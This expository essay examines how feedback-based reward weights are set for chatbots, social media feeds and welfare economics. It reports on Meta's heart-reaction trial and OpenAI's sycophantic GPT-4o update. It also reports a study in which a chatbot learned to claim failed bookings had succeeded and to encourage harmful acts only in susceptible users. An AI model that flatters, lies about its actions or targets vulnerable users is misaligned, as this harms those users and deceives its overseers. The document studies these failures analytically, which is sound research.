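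Some of the gain could also come from a change in what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots with live users, points out that a model can raise its score by encouraging prompts on which it already does well. Suppose companionship chats make up 10 percent of messages and get hearts 0.55 percent of the time, while all other messages get them 0.05 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 0.1 percent. If a warmer chatbot raises the share of companionship chats to 15 percent, the overall rate becomes 0.125 percent, a gain of 25 percent without any improvement in the answers. Meta did find gains within particular kinds of conversation, so a change in what people ask can't be the whole explanation.

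Hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model sometimes penalized the chatbot for refusing dangerous requests. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The safety violation rate still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is too generous, especially to the aggressive version.

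### A minimum instead of a weight

Han and colleagues suggest that Meta could prevent needless farewells by training for hearts only among answers that score high on helpfulness. Suppose a user says hello and the chatbot considers two replies, each scored from 0 to 10 on both objectives. An offer of help gets 8 for helpfulness and 3 for hearts, while a cheerful goodbye gets 6 for helpfulness and 9 for hearts. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.1, the offer wins by 5.9 to 5.1. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, the goodbye wins by 6.9 to 6.5. But if every answer must score at least 7 for helpfulness, the goodbye can't win, however many hearts it would attract. When the user really is leaving, a goodbye is helpful and can meet that minimum.

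The minimum would also fix a gap in the original training. Meta used each reward model on a separate set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently didn't score the answers that the chatbot was learning to make more lovable. Under the proposed rule, it would have to score them.

Someone still has to set the minimum, which is also a value choice. Helpfulness above 7 earns no extra reward, so training may reduce it to 7 in exchange for a slightly better chance of a heart. Han and colleagues didn't test the proposal. For now, they recommend trying several weights and rejecting those that produce visible tricks, which was enough to distinguish the moderate version from the aggressive one.

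### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was less successful at spotting the problem before release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was strikingly *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

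OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In the Meta trial, adding hearts likewise reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight, though nobody lowered its stated weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it gives these signals, so outsiders can't calculate how much the thumbs reward contributed.

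The new version did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, a decision it later called wrong.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers produced many candidate models with slightly different training recipes. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.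 OpenAI a chose HH anyway because of its user metrics.

The trials with users were a poor check on the new reward because they relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs reactions will flatter them and then score better in a trial that counts thumbs reactions. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts provided information that the trials couldn't.

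By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to block releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

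OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would heavily weight long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But Bob, the hypothetical user whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist, would report high satisfaction for years, so measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't remove the incentive to change what people want.

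### Who chose the weights

In both cases, engineers chose the weights. Meta's engineers set the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and OpenAI's engineers decided how to combine the thumbs reward with the others. Users' feedback supplied a new objective but didn't determine its weight. Neither case directly tests learned weights, so the GPT-4o update alone doesn't show that they fail.

Feedback can still influence the weights when a company chooses among finished models. If Meta had released whichever version got the most hearts, its users would in effect have chosen the weight of 0.3, without knowing what they were giving up. OpenAI came closer to this when it used users' reactions to help select HH from candidates with different recipes. Its managers could have rejected HH, so they were responsible for the choice. But a company that always releases the winner of a user trial is learning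 its weights from feedback, though slowly.

The new objectives also made value choices harder to see. To find out what their model had learned from hearts, Han and colleagues had to read sample conversations and run a program that detects positive tone. They note that users, not researchers, had defined this reward. A company can publish that it gives hearts a weight of 0.3 without anyone knowing that this also rewards cheerfulness and saying goodbye, and penalizes refusals.

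### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on approval could produce a chatbot that misbehaves only with susceptible users, which could be harder to detect than one that flatters everyone. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

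In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The model had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds.

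Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and rated harmful encouragement poorly. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users and to give everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as some other cue distinguished the two groups.

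This behavior is easy to miss in averages, and the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2 percent of its users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Two percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million.

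The remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When a model trained on the therapy task was allowed to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, which could easily mislead a reviewer.

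These conversations were only one or two turns long, so a short planning horizon didn't prevent the manipulation. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and didn't find much more harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

The experiments show that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. Except in their tests of remedies, approval was also the only reward, whereas hearts made up at most 23 percent of the weight in Meta's trial. Still, the targeting result requires only that a small minority of users rate harmful advice highly, which is easy to believe.

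Paid raters have an advantage over users as a source of feedback. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves during a conversation, and a chatbot with a memory may have even more information about them, so it could learn tricks that work on particular users.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

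Meta has since become more cautious about training directly on reactions, at least for one of its products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by how many people used the characters and how much they used them. In week-long randomized trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement.

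Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that such models are "unsuitable for direct optimization" and gave four reasons:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the reward favors long answers over questions.
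- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, so the reward favors flattery.
- Some activities get a higher share of positive reactions than others, so a reward model can do well by recognizing romantic role-play, for example, without judging the quality of the answer.
- A user's good mood may come from earlier messages, but the latest answer gets the credit.

Meta now uses predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, reward models rank them, and the best answer goes into the training data if its score is high enough. The main reward comes from trained annotators' preferences. In the heart trial, Han and colleagues' method also selected the best of four answers, but the reactions now have less influence.

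The twelfth version shows why Meta limited that influence. A reward model trained on user conversations rated its answers above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so in only 43.7 percent. In the live trial, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use fell by 2.9 percent. The chatbot also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent as a warning. This limit is based on a handful of releases and one clear failure, but comparing two reward models trained on different data is a sensible precaution.

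Correcting the reward may not remove a habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the chatbot's answers before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction. If a trick raises one of them, developers can see which one and reverse its sign in the reward. This makes the trade-off easier to inspect, but developers have to decide which behaviors are good or bad.

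All of these methods can raise engagement without making anyone better off. Nie and colleagues report two real improvements, fewer needless refusals and fewer violations of the instructions that define each character, but they don't report whether people who spent more time with the characters were later glad they did.

### The case for user feedback

Han and colleagues' main argument for using reactions is that annotators who follow a company's guidelines don't necessarily want what users want. An annotator can judge whether a recipe is clear but doesn't know that the user has no oven. Annotators also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of answers. The study's trained reward models predicted about 71 percent of the choices on which all three agreed, but only about 60 percent when the test used one annotator's choice, picked at random,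 which was hardly better than an untrained model.

Reward models based on annotators' choices also become outdated. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61 percent of the choices in that month's live conversations with annotators, but only 50 to 51 percent in three later batches, which is no better than guessing. Retraining on the December batch raised accuracy on that batch to 67 percent. The annotation guidelines had hardly changed, so the likely cause is that the conversations had. A frozen reward model may therefore become less accurate even if nobody's values change.

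Some reactions are also better evidence than a heart. Cursor, whose coding model learns from programmers' responses, reports that the model's edits remained in the code 2.3 percent more often after this training and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 percent. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to see whether it works. Few conversations about relationships or politics give users a similar chance to test the advice or claims they receive. Even with GPT-4o, training on user reactions seems to have mostly made the model more appealing. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes training on head-to-head choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

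The strongest evidence for listening to users comes from the GPT-4o episode itself. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem and its managers had overruled the testers who noticed it, but users began complaining right away. One asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A fixed reward would not have prevented every such mistake, and without public reactions OpenAI might have taken much longer to find this one.

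However, users exposed the fault through written complaints, while the thumbs reactions had favored the faulty behavior. A company can take complaints seriously without automatically turning every reaction into a reward. Complaints also work best against obvious faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and a less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August.

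*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests why milder flattery can last longer. It simulates users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and who update their beliefs perfectly. These users quickly learn to distrust an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a less extreme one can still lead some of them into false beliefs. Real users are unlikely to do better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, but their reporting can't establish how much training on user reactions contributed.

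People who dislike flattery may stop giving feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed a chatbot flattering them and then stopped conversing with it, using it only for practical tasks. If these users also stop rating conversations, a larger share of the ratings will come from people who enjoy flattery, and a system that learns from those ratings will flatter users more.

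Users disagree about what they want, too. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some people found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This gives each user some control over the trade-off between warmth and frankness, but the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be the most likely to choose one.

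## Ranking weights on social media platforms

Social media companies were ranking posts by people's reactions long before chatbot developers trained models on people's reactions, and outsiders know more about the weights the social media companies used. Leaked documents revealed many of Facebook's weights, and X, formerly Twitter, has published its own.

### How a feed ranks posts

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how platforms usually rank posts. When someone opens the app, a program quickly narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A second program predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each candidate, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. The platform then shows the posts roughly in order of the weighted sum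 of these probabilities, with adjustments such as limiting the number of posts from one person.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and an emoji reaction has a weight of 5. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking a recipe and a 1 percent chance of reacting to it, so the recipe scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. The same user has a 4 percent chance of liking a political rant and a 3 percent chance of reacting to it, so the rant scores 0.19 and appears first. If the reaction weight is 1.5 instead, the recipe scores 0.115 and the rant 0.085. The rant ranks above the recipe whenever the reaction weight is greater than 3.

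The ranking program keeps relearning the probabilities, but employees set the weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that these employees usually rely on trials with some users, surveys and their own judgment. Cursor's tool for programmers divides the work the same way.

Choosing which behaviors to count matters as much as weighting them. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous. It then switched to ranking them by how long it expected people to watch.

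### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook launched emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" worldwide in 2016, and by 2017 its ranking formula counted each one as five likes. The Washington Post reported this in October 2021, based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen had given to Congress and the financial regulator. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression (summarized in Nieman Lab, 2021). Staff soon warned that the extra weight could favor controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait.

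The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* give most of the later changes to the reaction weights, and Narayanan gives those for reshares:

| Date | Change (a like counts 1) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Every emoji reaction counts 5 |
| 2018 | "Angry" falls to 4, and a reshare counts 30 |
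| 2019 | Staff propose lower reaction weights, but the company drops the plan at the last moment |
| 2020 | Emoji reactions fall to 1.5, and reshares fall from 30 to 1.5 |
| By October 2021 | "Angry" counts 0, while "love" and "sad" count 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Part of the problem was that some people used the angry face on posts they disliked, as Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged them to do, without knowing that this led Facebook to show them more such posts.

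When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The company had hesitated for years over a possible trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active, but it found none, at least for this weight.

The Cato Institute objects that all the emojis had the fivefold weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook set out to reward anger. But a ranking depends on the differences between posts, and *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the Post's finding that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content.

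Facebook had a separate penalty for posts that its algorithms classified as harmful, which could cut a post's score in half. But according to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after the penalty.

### How publishers and parties responded

In 2018, Facebook introduced a new formula called "meaningful social interactions", which gave reshares a weight of 30. The formula was meant to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was helping divisive content go viral and so encouraging people to produce it. Facebook's own researchers in the European Union reported that political parties felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". The researchers added that this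 was leading parties toward more extreme policies.

The parties' account of Facebook's role in their negativity fits the incentives, though they have an obvious motive to blame Facebook and nobody can observe what they would have posted under the old formula. Some publishers were open about responding to the incentives. A former social media producer for Fox News told reporters that the channel deliberately posted divisive content to get comments. When Facebook cut the reshare weight in 2020, it left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this gave divisive posts a new advantage, though the leaked documents are inconclusive.

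Trials on users are poorly suited to detecting how publishers respond to new weights. If a company tries new weights on 1 percent of its users, publishers have little reason to change what they post, so the trial shows how people react to the old posts in a new order. Most trials are also short, so they can miss later effects. Facebook found that sending people more notifications increased their use of the app at first but reduced it over a year.

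### Weights for noisy signals

Milli, Pierson and Garg ask how a platform should choose its weights if it wants to show people what they would value on reflection. In their model, two producers each offer one item, and the user values one item more than the other. The platform predicts several behaviors for both items and ranks them by the weighted total. Each behavior has three properties:

- *Value-faithfulness* is how much higher the predicted behavior is, on average, for the better item.
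- *Noise* is the variance of the prediction error.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how much it costs a producer to increase the behavior without improving the item.

The user benefits when the better item is ranked first. Milli, Pierson and Garg prove that the weights most likely to achieve this are proportional to Σ⁻¹VF, where VF lists the value-faithfulness of each behavior and Σ contains the variances. Because the errors are independent, each behavior's weight is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance.

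For example, suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1. Likes are a better sign of value, with a value-faithfulness of 2, but they are rarer and harder to predict, so their variance is 4. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives 1 for clicks and 0.5 for likes, or weights of 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add to one. The better item leads by 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 on average. The error in the difference between the two items' totals has a variance of 2 × (4/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 4) = 16/9, so its standard deviation is also 4/3. A lead of one standard deviation puts the better item first 84 percent of the time.

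| Weight on clicks | Weight on likes | Better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 84% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 83% |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 0 | 1 | 76% |

The weights in the third row, set by value-faithfulness alone, do worse than equal weights on clicks and likes. Equal weights do nearly as well as the best ones, so in this example the platform gains more from using both signals than from fine-tuning the balance.

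If the platform gathers more data and the variance of likes falls from 4 to 1, the best weights become 1/3 for clicks and 2/3 for likes. The old weights are then out of date, even though users' values haven't changed. Noise also helps explain why companies often prefer weak signals. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views instead of thumbs-ups because there were orders of magnitude more completed views, and Netflix came to rely more on viewing than on ratings for a similar reason.

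### Effort that cancels out

Producers in the model can also manipulate the behaviors, for instance by writing a misleading headline to get clicks. Pushing up a behavior by e reduces the producer's payoff by ½ae², where a is the behavior's strategy-robustness. In equilibrium, each producer pushes up a behavior by fw/a, where w is the behavior's weight and f measures how much a small increase in an item's total raises its chance of ranking first.

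Suppose a is 0.1 for clicks and 1 for likes. With the best weights for users, f is about 0.18. Each producer then raises its predicted clicks by 0.18 × (2/3)/0.1, or about 1.2, which is more than the real difference of 1 between the items. Because both producers do this, their efforts cancel out, and the better item still ranks first 84 percent of the time. But each producer has put in effort equal to about 7.5 percent of the value of ranking first, and neither has gained anything.

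Putting all the weight on likes would cut this waste to about 0.006 per producer, because likes are harder to manipulate, but it would also reduce the user's chance of seeing the better item first to 76 percent. As in the multitask model of bonuses, the designer may want to put less weight on a measure that is easy to inflate, but here the lower weight benefits only the producers.

The two producers' efforts to manipulate the ranking cancel out because manipulation is equally hard for both and doesn't change what the item is worth to the user. Neither assumption fits the Facebook case well. A party that is comfortable with angry posts can produce them more easily than a rival that isn't, so it will rise in the ranking. If both parties become nastier, readers get a worse feed whichever one ranks first. Milli, Pierson and Garg point out that their result would fail if effort improved the items.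 It would also fail if effort made them worse.

### A test on Facebook links

Milli, Pierson and Garg applied their formula to data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, with counts of likes and five emoji reactions. They assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit to a user and any other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They estimated the best weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links, considering only links with at least 100,000 views.

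Weights based on both value-faithfulness and noise, which favored "love" and "wow", produced more user value than two alternatives. One alternative used Facebook's reported weights, which stayed the same all year and gave each emoji five times the weight of a like. The other set the weights by value-faithfulness alone. The weights that allowed for noise also put fewer links that fact-checkers had rated false, and more links from high-quality websites, at the top of the ranking.

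The results for misinformation and website quality are more persuasive than the result for user value, because the formula wasn't designed to improve either of them. The user value result depends on the assumption about "love". A good report on an earthquake may draw mostly "sad" reactions and could score too low. Hearts in Meta's chatbot trial had a similar flaw, since they rewarded farewells.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the new ranking by reordering links that had already received reactions in Facebook's own feed, so no users saw it. They took the reaction rates from the same month they were ranking, and only the weights came from earlier data. Publishers also had no chance to respond to the new ranking. If Facebook adopted these weights, publishers would presumably start trying to elicit "love" and "wow" reactions, and the next month's estimates would include the reactions they had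 elicited. Milli, Pierson and Garg caution that periodically re-estimating weights isn't always the best response to such behavior, and suggest that people may be better than automated methods at anticipating it.

The test is encouraging for learned weights, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of updating them, because Facebook's weights were both fixed and chosen by a cruder method. A fairer comparison would estimate the weights once, in January, and keep them for the rest of the year. The learned weights also depended on a fixed value judgment, the researchers' decision to use "love" as the standard.

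### What X has published

Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the release as heavily redacted but found no sign that the code was inauthentic. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 27, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. Twitter soon halved the reply weight to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

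In Twitter's ranking, reporting a post to moderators had a weight of about −369, 738 times the size of the weight on a like. Reports are rare, so this doesn't mean they dominated the ranking. A 5 percent chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.037. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also warned that people could use the published code to game the ranking.

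X released a new system in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that it predicts engagement with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and no longer uses hand-engineered features. Features are the inputs to the predictions, such as facts about a post or its author, so dropping the hand-engineered ones doesn't mean X stopped setting weights by hand. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the document that accompanies the code, still describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predicted behaviors.

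Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that X added the working values of the weights on August 13. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, lists the values from a December release. Mick is an X user who reads each release with Claude's help and posts advice for people who want a larger audience.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
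|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Bookmark | 0 | 0 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 7 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 28 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 | 28 |
| Block | −31.2 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −331 |

The weight on copying a link fell from the equivalent of 40 likes to 28 in under four months. Over the same period, the penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 to 47.52, 52.272, 53.07 and then 55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10 percent and the last is almost exactly 5 percent, which looks more like staff making round adjustments than a program estimating what users want. If so, these are fixed weights that people revise every few weeks.

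When a platform often revises its weights and publishes them, the platform and the people who post on it keep adjusting quickly to each other. Once people know that a copied link is worth 28 likes, they have a reason to ask readers to copy links, and X's code now includes a check for posts that do this. A spam check that uses X's Grok model also labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the label for replies, predicted replies to a labeled post don't count toward its ranking, though Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on. If it is on, a published weight of 20 applies only when Grok doesn't label the post as fishing for the response, and outsiders can inspect that labeling much less easily than the weight.

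### Engagement and stated preferences

Publishing the weights doesn't show whether users would endorse them. In a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with those in a feed that showed the newest first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

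When Milli, Carroll and colleagues instead ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But this ranking may have favored tweets that agreed with users' existing views. Weights that users endorse can therefore be a problem for anyone who thinks a feed should expose people to disagreement.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a more recent study with 715 X users. Researchers surveyed them about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then used the answers to score posts in each user's "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects, and "Following" feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Because the comparison was with a feed of chosen accounts,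 some of the mismatch might appear in any feed that includes strangers, even one that didn't rank by engagement. The researchers built a browser extension that reorders posts by users' stated values, and they too warn that it could echo users' own tastes.

According to Narayanan, Facebook surveyed users in early 2021 about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to predict the answers, so that it could show fewer of the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one. Facebook learned from users which posts counted as bad, but it decided for itself how much usage to give up to show fewer of them.

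Another option is to let each user decide how posts are ranked. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a Bluesky feed that shows users how it ranks posts and lets them change the ranking. A user who sees too many angry posts can adjust the feed without waiting for a company to run a trial, but political parties and publishers will still write for whatever ranking most people use.

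## Welfare weights stated in surveys, inferred from policy and fixed in guidance

A government that builds a road has to weigh everyone's gains and losses together, whereas a social media company can give each user a different ranking. Cost-benefit analysts usually estimate what each person would pay to get a benefit or avoid a harm, then add up the amounts. Some economists think a dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, so they multiply each amount by a welfare weight before adding.

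### From a social welfare function to a weight

A *social welfare function* is a rule that combines the well-being of everyone in a society into one score. The simplest version adds up people's utilities. If each extra dollar adds less to a person's utility than the one before, giving a dollar to a poorer person raises the total more than giving it to a richer one.

A common formula for the utility of an income y is y^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or the logarithm of y if ε is 1. An extra dollar then adds y^(−ε) to utility. Dividing this by what a dollar adds at some reference income, usually the national median, gives the weight:

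weight = (reference income / income)^ε

The exponent ε is the *elasticity of marginal utility*. When income rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about ε percent. With an ε of 1.4, someone at half the reference income gets a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and someone at twice the reference income gets about 0.38.

| ε | A quarter of the reference income | Half | Twice | Four times |
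|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 1.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Suppose the town can move a truck route from a richer street to a poorer one with the same number of households. Each household on the richer street has twice the median income and would pay $300 a year to be rid of the noise. Each household on the poorer street has half the median income and would pay $100 a year to avoid it. Without weights, the move gains $200 a year for each pair of households. With an ε of 1.4, the gain counts as $114 and the loss as $264, so the town should leave the trucks where they are. The weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss only if ε is below about 0.79. The town would therefore make the same decision with an ε of 1.3, but would move the route if it used no weights.

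Defenders of the unweighted sum point out that each richer household could pay a poorer one $200, which would leave both $100 better off. But the town can move the trucks without arranging those payments.

The exponent can combine a factual judgment with an ethical one. How quickly extra money loses its value to a person is a question of fact, at least in principle. A society may also want to give extra priority to people who are badly off, which makes the weights fall faster as income rises. Studies of how people save or buy insurance can help answer only the factual question.

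Even the factual question is difficult when it involves comparing different people. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* points out that a person's choices reveal the shape of their utility function but not its scale. If one person gets twice as much utility from every dollar as another with the same income, the first should have twice the weight, but both would make the same choices about saving and insurance. Adding up Bob's ratings from before and after his conversion raised the same problem.

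### Asking politicians and the public

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch described a method for estimating politicians' weights by interviewing them in his Nobel lecture, *From Utopian Theory to Practical Applications* (1970). An expert offers a politician pairs of hypothetical economic outcomes and varies them until the politician finds the two equally good. For instance, a minister might be unable to choose between 5 percent unemployment with a trade deficit of 10 billion kroner and 4 percent unemployment with a deficit of 13 billion. A percentage point of unemployment then counts as much as 3 billion kroner of deficit.

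The expert next works out the best feasible plan under these weights and shows it to the politicians. If they dislike it, the expert revises the weights and tries again. This resembles the *review and adjust* method in reinforcement learning in that the politicians can react to a concrete plan. But politicians often have good reason to keep their priorities vague, since opponents can quote a stated trade-off between jobs and debt against them.

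Surveys can ask the public similar questions or avoid asking about trade-offs. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 to estimate how much an extra dollar raises reported happiness at different incomes. Their estimates of ε, roughly the percentage by which this gain shrinks when income rises by 1%, ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined figure of 1.26. Such close agreement is encouraging, but the method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale means as much as a step from 8 to 9. Viscusi objects to using happiness scores at all, because reported happiness falls and then rises over a lifetime, while the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death rises and then falls.

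Another kind of question uses the economist Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket that carries money from the rich to the poor. Suppose the bucket takes $100 from someone at twice the median income and delivers what is left to someone at half the median. The transfer is worthwhile if at least $14 arrives when ε is 1.4, $25 when ε is 1, and $50 when ε is 0.5. A person who would stop the transfer once half the money leaks away therefore has an ε of 0.5.

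Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) found that Finns seemed much less averse to inequality when asked about a transfer that loses some of the money on the way than when choosing between whole distributions of income. An official could probably find a survey to support either low or high welfare weights.

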